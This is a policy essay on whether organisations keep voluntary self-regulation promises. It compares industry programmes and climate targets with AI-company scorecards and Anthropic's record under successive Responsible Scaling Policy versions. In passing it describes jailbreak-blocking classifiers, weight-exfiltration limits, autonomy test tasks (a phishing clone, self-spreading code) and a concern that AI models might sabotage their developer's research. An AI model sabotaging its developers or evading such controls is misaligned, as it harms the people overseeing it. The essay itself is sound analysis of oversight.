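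Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified types of action but set no pollution levels. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, which it could do by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

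American law required plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry, and tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies.

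Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members. In two of the four main models they improved more slowly, and in the other two there was no clear difference. The second pair of models compared each plant or company with itself over time. This removes many hidden differences between members and non-members, but it means the programme's effect can be estimated only from those that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up. They also found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members.

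Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Members' pollution fell after they joined Responsible Care, but a comparison with non-members showed that the program was not the reason. Someone who looked only at members might have credited it. It would be just as easy to credit safety frameworks for improvements in AI companies' safeguards that happened because customers wanted them or because the technology got better.

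The result may understate the programme's effect. Members may have reported their releases more fully than other companies, and King and Lenox didn't measure other matters the codes covered, such as worker safety and emergency planning. Still, toxic releases had worried the public most, and the programme made no visible difference to them.

King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. A company could benefit from the reputation of membership and leave the expensive work to others. They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators, which Joseph Rees had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and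 less competition, so penalties may not explain the whole difference. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check on members.

### When a promise to self-police was followed by better conduct

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared conditions under which companies followed through. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Some plants committed to doing this, and Short and Toffel examined whether those plants then complied better with the law.

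Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises to reform the worst companies. Plants that made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties were also less likely to keep it than those that made it without one.

This last result and King and Lenox's explanation, which blamed the absence of penalties, can both be right because they concern different stages. Short and Toffel looked at threats that came before the promise, when a company may sign up just to make the threat go away. King and Lenox were concerned with what happens to a company that breaks a promise it has already made. A plant under regular inspection also faces penalties if inspectors find a violation, even if nobody forced it to promise anything. The plants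 chose whether to commit, so these results are correlations as well, though the comparison over time makes them more persuasive than a single survey would be.

### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Unlike buyback plans, corporate climate targets have a deadline, by which the company has either met the target or missed it. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu identified 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020, and tried to establish the outcome for each.

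| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | about 60% |
| Missed | 88 | 9% |
| Disappeared from the company's reporting | 320 | 31% |

For every company that openly missed its target, more than three let the target disappear. If all of those companies also missed, the failure rate would be 39% instead of 9%. The 60% success rate may also overstate how well companies keep their pledges, because they set their own targets and could choose easy ones, and because the pandemic cut business activity in the year the targets ended.

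Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures. Companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share price, the tone of their press coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Press coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of a target by announcing it, and lose very little if it then missed. An AI company that publishes a framework may be in the same position, unless someone records each promise and checks it when it falls due.

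### What might predict whether a promise is kept

These studies suggest several features that could help an organisation keep its word, but none of the studies was an experiment. A company that intends to keep a promise may also word it precisely, set a date and put somebody in charge. Those features would then be correlated with kept promises without causing them, and another company could copy the wording without becoming more likely to keep its promises.

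Experiments have tested a few of these features, mostly in other settings. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) reviews decades of research in which people given a specific, difficult goal consistently did better than people told to do their best. In Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), people proofreading texts found more errors when they had evenly spaced deadlines than when they had to hand everything in at the end. Both findings are about individuals doing tasks they usually had no reason to avoid, whereas a company has a reason to avoid keeping a promise to delay a launch.

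An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested outside monitoring of industrial plants, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The plants faced a legal limit and had made no voluntary pledge, but the experiment shows that an outside check can change conduct and that it matters who picks and pays the checker.

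The best evidence on the effect of putting someone in charge is about hiring. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for diversity later saw broader increases in the share of women and black people in management than workplaces that relied on training managers to be less biased. Training was also associated with better results where someone had that responsibility.

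The table lists the candidate predictors. Whether they hold for AI companies depends on those companies' own records.

| Feature of the promise or its setting | Evidence | Causal or correlational? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Locke and Latham: specific goals improve performance. King and Lenox: codes that set no pollution level brought no faster improvement. | Causal for individuals, correlational for companies |
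| Deadline | Ariely and Wertenbroch: spaced deadlines improve work. Jiang and colleagues: 31% of dated targets still disappeared. | Causal for individuals, descriptive for companies |
| Low cost when the promise falls due | Chan and colleagues, in the account by the University of Illinois News Bureau: companies in distress completed fewer buybacks. | Correlational |
| Named owner | Kalev and colleagues: workplaces that assigned responsibility for diversity made broader gains. | Correlational, over time |
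| Resources | Christensen and Donovan: Intel's factories moved away from the product its leaders officially favoured. | One case study |
| Outside monitoring | Duflo and colleagues: independent auditors led plants to pollute less. Short and Toffel: closely watched plants followed through more. | Causal for audits under a legal limit, correlational for voluntary promises |
| Sanctions | King and Lenox: a code without penalties failed. Short and Toffel: promises made under threat were less likely to last. | Correlational, and dependent on when the threat comes |
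| Managers' incentives | Westphal and Zajac: companies whose chief executives had more power over the board bought slightly fewer of the shares they had announced. | Correlational |
| Past record | Short and Toffel: plants that had often broken the law kept fewer promises. Westphal and Zajac: companies that had left a pay plan unused bought back fewer shares. | Correlational |

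## What do outside scorecards of AI companies find?

Jiang and colleagues could classify climate targets as met or missed because each target had a number and a year. Few AI safety promises have both, so outsiders have mostly graded AI companies against rubrics they wrote themselves.

A grade can reflect how much a company's framework requires, how openly the company reports, or whether it did what it wrote. Only the last shows whether the company carried out its framework, and it is the hardest to observe. The three can differ widely. For example, a company that promises only to "consider" testing a model can keep that promise without running any tests.

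### The promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments are broader than a safety framework. They include testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding model weights, but also protecting children and labelling AI-generated images.

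*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity measures for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

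Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, a high score doesn't mean that the pledge changed anything. The study can't test this because, unlike King and Lenox's, it covers only companies that signed.

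The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can tell where they came from scored highest, at 92%. Half of the companies received the points even though they made no models that generate sound or images. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Protecting model weights scored lowest, with an average of 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for all the dangers named in the commitment on testing.

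A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. The companies had not promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the eleven companies with no points for security also hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so others could probably disclose more.

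The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment says only that companies will protect children, and the researchers decided to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

In the categories used earlier for frameworks, a "yes" roughly means that a promise was kept at least in part, and many "no" answers would count as "cannot be determined". The 53% is therefore better evidence of how much companies can show they did than of how much they actually did.

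### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. They had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By then, nine of the sixteen original signatories had a finished framework, and xAI had a draft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs within the previous eight days, so the deadline probably had some effect.

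xAI's final version, in August 2025, brought the total to ten. In June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Four more companies signed after the summit. Of these, Magic and Nvidia appear in METR's index with a framework, while 01.AI and MiniMax appear without one. That makes twelve out of twenty.

56% of the original signatories kept the promise on time, or 63% counting xAI's late final version. This is a modest rate for a promise that takes little more than staff time to keep. Some companies that missed the deadline may have had little to write about. Inflection AI, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But Mistral and Z.ai still develop large models, and their frameworks are more than a year late.

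The promise to publish a framework is also procedural. Anthropic's long policy and xAI's much thinner one count equally toward the number of published frameworks, and that number would be the same even if no company followed its framework.

### How much the texts demand

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, grades what companies have written. In its first ratings, which TIME reported in October 2024, it scored six companies from 0 to 5 on their testing of models and their plans for managing risk. Anthropic came first with 2.2 and xAI last with 0. In July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. xAI had published its draft framework between the two editions, so SaferAI had a text to score.

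The newer ratings use 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the principle, and 100% if it has put exemplary measures into practice. A framework is good evidence of whether a company mentions a principle, but weak evidence of whether it has put such measures into practice.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them by how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Nearly all the companies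 failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, to state the level of ability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for dangers nobody had yet thought of.

Anthropic's score of 35% measures how close its framework comes to a demanding ideal, not the share of its promises it kept. The same kind of document scores much higher against an easier standard. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge compared companies' policies with 42 practices recommended by the British government. Microsoft scored 75%, even though its policy on scaling up more capable models mainly pointed to one that OpenAI hadn't finished writing.

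Companies do better still when a survey only checks which elements their frameworks contain. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include safeguards for released models, and nine specify when or how often the company will test. But only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A company that doesn't do this could test on schedule and still miss a dangerous ability.

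Sam Coggins and colleagues looked at a single framework more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They used affordance analysis, a method for studying how the design of objects and technologies shapes what people do. For instance, a locked gate keeps drivers out, a speed bump discourages speeding, and an open road allows drivers to go as they like. Coggins and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's text to identify which actions it demands of the company, which it only requests or encourages, and which it allows.

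An outside analysis found that OpenAI's safety framework asks the company to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in a large catalogue that MIT researchers maintain. It also found that the framework encourages the release of models with a medium level of dangerous ability and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Its framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number, so OpenAI's leaders could release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaching the text, provided they judged the safeguards sufficient.

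The paper's title is harsher than a reader of OpenAI's framework might expect, because the framework does oblige the company to follow a process, although it doesn't guarantee the outcome. This kind of analysis can't show how OpenAI's leaders used their discretion, and they may have followed the group's advice every time.

### What the Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a broad index of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI (2.28),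 Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

Some of the indicators have little to do with keeping promises, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still do badly on them. For example, the evidence on information sharing includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence.

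In another area, the experts graded the safety frameworks themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but got a D-, one step below xAI, which has one. The experts gave the two companies some credit for their safety teams and for signing general commitments. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. That is a reasonable objection to the texts, but weaker promises are easier to keep, so a company that removes a demanding promise before it falls due could get a lower grade for its text and a better record of keeping its promises.

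The risk assessment area comes closest to measuring what companies do, because the experts graded tests that companies had run and ignored tests they had only announced. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial on the models in question to measure how much access to the model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The experts judged companies against good practice in general, so a company could lose marks for skipping a trial it had never promised.

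The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't rely on other people's checks, because its experts found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. When outsiders do test a model, the company often limits what they may publish or pays them, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors.

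### How one company's scores diverge

The institute's survey asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. The last column of the table shows their answers beside the other scores. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these answers.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | SaferAI's score for the text, July 2025 | Safety Index grade for the framework, 2026 | Safety Index grade for information sharing, 2026 | Company's answer on implementation, 2026 |
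|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | B- | B+ | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | B- | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | B- | Fully implemented |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | C- | D+ | Substantially implemented |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | D | D | No answer |

Google DeepMind's results vary the most across the scorecards. Google could document most of its White House commitments and ranked third of sixteen companies. SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind's framework fourth of these five, yet Google DeepMind was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute that it had put every part of its framework into practice.

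All of this could be true. A framework that demands less is easier to implement in full. Google DeepMind said it had implemented everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected", so if its tests found no model at the threshold in some area, it could have built no safeguard there and still have answered truthfully. Its answer also concerns the April 2026 version of its framework, which SaferAI's 2025 score doesn't cover.

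The index is inconsistent about Google DeepMind. Its survey appendix shows the answer "fully implemented", while its table of Seoul signatories lists implementation as still in progress. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of their frameworks. Both were asked to name the missing parts, but neither did so in its published survey answer.

OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments, but it gave the most modest answer of the four, more than two years after its first framework. It may have done less than the others, or it may have been more candid. To find out, someone would have to compare particular promises with what the company did.

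## How did Anthropic carry out its first two scaling policies?

Anthropic is the easiest company to check because it keeps every old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and has published a list of its own lapses. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, version 2.1 on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May. Version 2.2 stayed in force until February 2026.

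### What an AI Safety Level was

In version 1.0, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, including Claude 2, which might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be much use. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic admitted that the scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", and left ASL-4 to be defined later.

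Each level required security measures to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model, and further measures before anyone used it. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Version 2.0 redefined an AI Safety Level as only a set of safeguards, and set separate capability thresholds to determine when each set was required. This let Anthropic match safeguards to particular dangers. For example, a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher would need ASL-3 security against theft but not necessarily the ASL-3 filters against misuse.

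### Four shortfalls in the first year

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its scaling policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, all related to testing. All its models were at ASL-2 while version 1.0 was in force, so no promise to stop had been triggered.

Under its first testing schedule, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. Because that sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, at least one test should fall between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning from 100 units upwards. A model tested at 90 units would pass, but its next test would be due by 360 units, while it was still well below the dangerous level.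 If the tests gave no warning until 400 units, a model could pass at 390 and not be tested again until 1,560, well above the dangerous level.

In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide this sixfold buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident ones. Version 1.0 had stated the buffer only as an aim, so this was hardly a clear breach. In Version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the buffer and called for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. It explained in the changelog that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to say how large a buffer should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, but without the buffer it no longer had a calculation to show that the interval was short enough.

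Version 1.0 also required tests "every 3 months", regardless of compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic missed this deadline by three days, which it used to improve its methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Version 2.0 required a full assessment after "six months' worth" of such improvements to a model, ideally finished within about another month. The three-day delay was a weak reason to add three months. Anthropic's better argument was that the old deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. The drawback is that a model can improve for twice as long before anyone fully reassesses it.

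Another of the lapses supports that argument. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it was important to test models with "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques", since someone who stole a model would try hard to get the most out of it. But some of the tests lacked best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) or chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step), which Anthropic itself called basic techniques. A model tested without them may look less capable than it is, so this lapse mattered more for safety than a late report. It was also the clearest breach of the four, because testing without basic techniques is not close to Anthropic's best. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. Version 2.0 required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning, software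 tools and expert prompting, and to do at least some basic fine-tuning themselves.

The remaining shortfall was in the tests of whether a model could act on its own. Version 1.0 listed five tasks of a kind meant to take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and collect the access keys of people who used it. In another, it had to write a program that would spread to poorly protected computers as they joined a network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the ASL-3 threshold if it passed half the tasks.

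Anthropic had called these tasks "placeholders" and expected to change them. In its latest round of tests, it changed them without amending the policy, which would have required the board's approval. The word "placeholders" seems to permit this, but the policy also defined ASL-3 by success on the listed tasks, so it is equally reasonable to think the change required an amendment. Mintzberg would probably have approved of the change itself, since Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better measure. Version 2.0 named no tasks and instead required Anthropic to make a case, using the best tests at the time, that a model was far enough below the threshold.

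Version 2.0 also made a larger change that was not on the list of shortfalls. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half the autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the ability to do a wide range of such tasks was only a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, and Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached it. Anthropic said it no longer believed this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards.

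Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. Version 2.0 would have allowed the three-day delay, the changed tasks and the missing buffer. Anthropic's conduct would therefore match version 2.0 better than it matched the earlier policy, partly because Anthropic rewrote its promises.

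### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 evaluations "before we first train ASL-3 models", so that it would always have rules ready for the next model. The detailed clauses covered the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of those abilities. They did not mention ASL-4 safeguards, but a looser promise elsewhere to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" could reasonably have led a reader to expect those too.

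Version 2.0 moved the deadline from training to release. Anthropic now promised to publish the thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards and, before deploying any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, to check whether it crossed them. Version 2.1 added two higher thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require at least some ASL-4 safeguards, but left the details for later.

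Version 2.1 also dropped the general promise to define each level's evaluations before reaching the level below. Anthropic explained in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The short notice on its website mentioned the new promise but not the removal of the old one.

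Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed warning tests, which the current policy still lacked.

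Anthropic kept the narrower promise in version 2.0 by publishing the higher thresholds in March and checking Opus 4 against them before release. The policy did not set out the warning tests promised in 2023, but Anthropic had removed that promise before it was due, so the omission was not a breach. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure does not limit which commitments they can remove.

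### ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

The release of Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is also the best evidence that Anthropic carried out a demanding promise. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the required safeguards even if it was unsure whether the model had done so. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold. But in internal tests, the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in a TIME interview quoted by Obsolete. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards.

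Anthropic described this as a precaution its policy allowed, but the policy required it. If safeguards were due only after proof of danger, a company could avoid them by running weak tests or disputing the results, but under version 2.2, weak tests were supposed to count against release.

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They blocked a narrow class of dangerous answers as the model wrote them, and other systems checked conversations afterwards for signs of jailbreaks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and planned to use each new jailbreak to generate similar ones and retrain the classifiers on them.

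Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and an intruder could send out only one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being caught.

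The classifiers used what Anthropic called a moderate amount of additional computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic expected the security standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It had published a non-binding plan for the safeguards in October 2024, and the layers of classifiers and monitoring it launched the following May resemble that plan. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for the standard even though its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it. This fits METR's argument that a promise to stop makes developers prepare early.

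The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic never had to choose between following its policy and launching the model. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic would spend money and staff time to keep a promise, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a finished model.

The standard Anthropic met was also narrower than the one in version 1.0. In 2023, it had promised that world-class experts would try to get dangerous help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction from any ASL-3 model, and it expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. The May 2025 safeguards covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker get one detailed answer after another. Anthropic did not try to stop the model from giving out single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the formula for sarin.

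### The insider change

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 security had to prevent from stealing the model weights.

| Version | Insider risk covered by ASL-3 security | Insider risk left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Insider threats in general, with controls that require several people to act together | No stated exception |
| 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "Most insider risk" | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
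| 2.2 (from 14 May 2025) | Insiders without any access to systems that process model weights | Insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone compromised by a state |

Anthropic called the last group "sophisticated" insiders but defined them by their access rather than their skill. The standard did not cover an engineer who could request an hour's access to the right system, even if that engineer had no experience of stealing anything.

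Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave two reasons. First, the biological danger it had in mind came from many people using an unprotected model. A universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft was, and relatively few employees could steal the weights. Second, its main worry about models that could automate AI research was that the models themselves would sabotage the company's work from inside.

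Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could access systems that process weights, and they might be a large share of the technical staff. Outside criminals, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is poorly protected against its own engineers may also be poorly protected against hackers. Critics also thought people might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons, and that it could then spread to others who would misuse it.

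They were most suspicious of the timing. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it is hard to see why the company needed to lower that standard in the week before launch. Anthropic might have been relying on temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or a late review might have found a gap that the company covered until the policy changed. It might also have been in breach for a short time. The security standard applied as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If that happened before 14 May, the stricter wording applied to Opus 4's weights in the meantime. The new wording was in force on the day of release, but Anthropic has not published the date when it could no longer rule out the threshold, so outsiders cannot determine whether it complied with version 2.1.

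Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. To use this clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic instead made an ordinary amendment, which had a similar effect on this part of the standard and required neither step.

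Anthropic continued to defend itself against its own staff after the change. The rule that two people must authorise access to the weights makes theft harder for any insider, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders. But after 14 May, a gap in that protection no longer put the company in breach of its policy.

### Judging Opus 4.5 and 4.6

By late 2025, Anthropic was struggling to apply a different threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out the threshold by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that can do those tasks needs a fuller assessment. Testing whether it could replace a junior researcher is much harder, because a researcher's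 work includes choosing what to try next and noticing when a result looks wrong.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already noted the difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It still determined that the next model, Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold.

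This contrasts awkwardly with May 2025, when uncertainty about biological weapons led Anthropic to turn on the safeguards for Opus 4. The clause on doubt applied to both thresholds, but with Opus 4.6 Anthropic resolved its uncertainty about AI research by judgement, in favour of the lower level. A strict reader could argue that the difficulty of ruling out the AI research threshold was reason enough to treat it as crossed. Anthropic's defenders could reply that a subjective assessment can still be sound, and that the policy never promised a purely numerical test.

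Anthropic had less to gain than one might expect from judging that a model had not crossed AI R&D-4. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced for Opus 4, and an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Crossing it would have demanded more under version 2.0, when Anthropic expected a model at this level to need security strong enough to stop attacks by states. Version 2.1 moved that requirement up to the next threshold.

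Anthropic also did some of the extra work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely only on its threshold judgements. It published the first report under this promise, for Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Sabotage was the danger Anthropic most associated with models at this level, so the report dealt with much the same concern as an affirmative case would have. It also gave outsiders more of Anthropic's reasoning to examine than the threshold decision alone would have.

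Version 2.2 required an affirmative case before Anthropic could go ahead with a model that crossed the threshold. Anthropic had promised the report outside the policy, with Opus 4.5. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which made regular Risk Reports part of the policy itself.

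## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and what has it done since?

In the executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Anthropic promised some safeguards regardless of what other companies did. It recommended stronger ones to the whole industry but would not promise to adopt them on its own.

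### What the new policy requires

The new policy centers on a table with a row for each of four dangers. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each row describes a level of AI ability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what Anthropic recommends to every leading developer.

One row covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this level if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can design such a weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It also makes a recommendation to the industry that is much harder to meet, which is that developers should have a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal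 its weights. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

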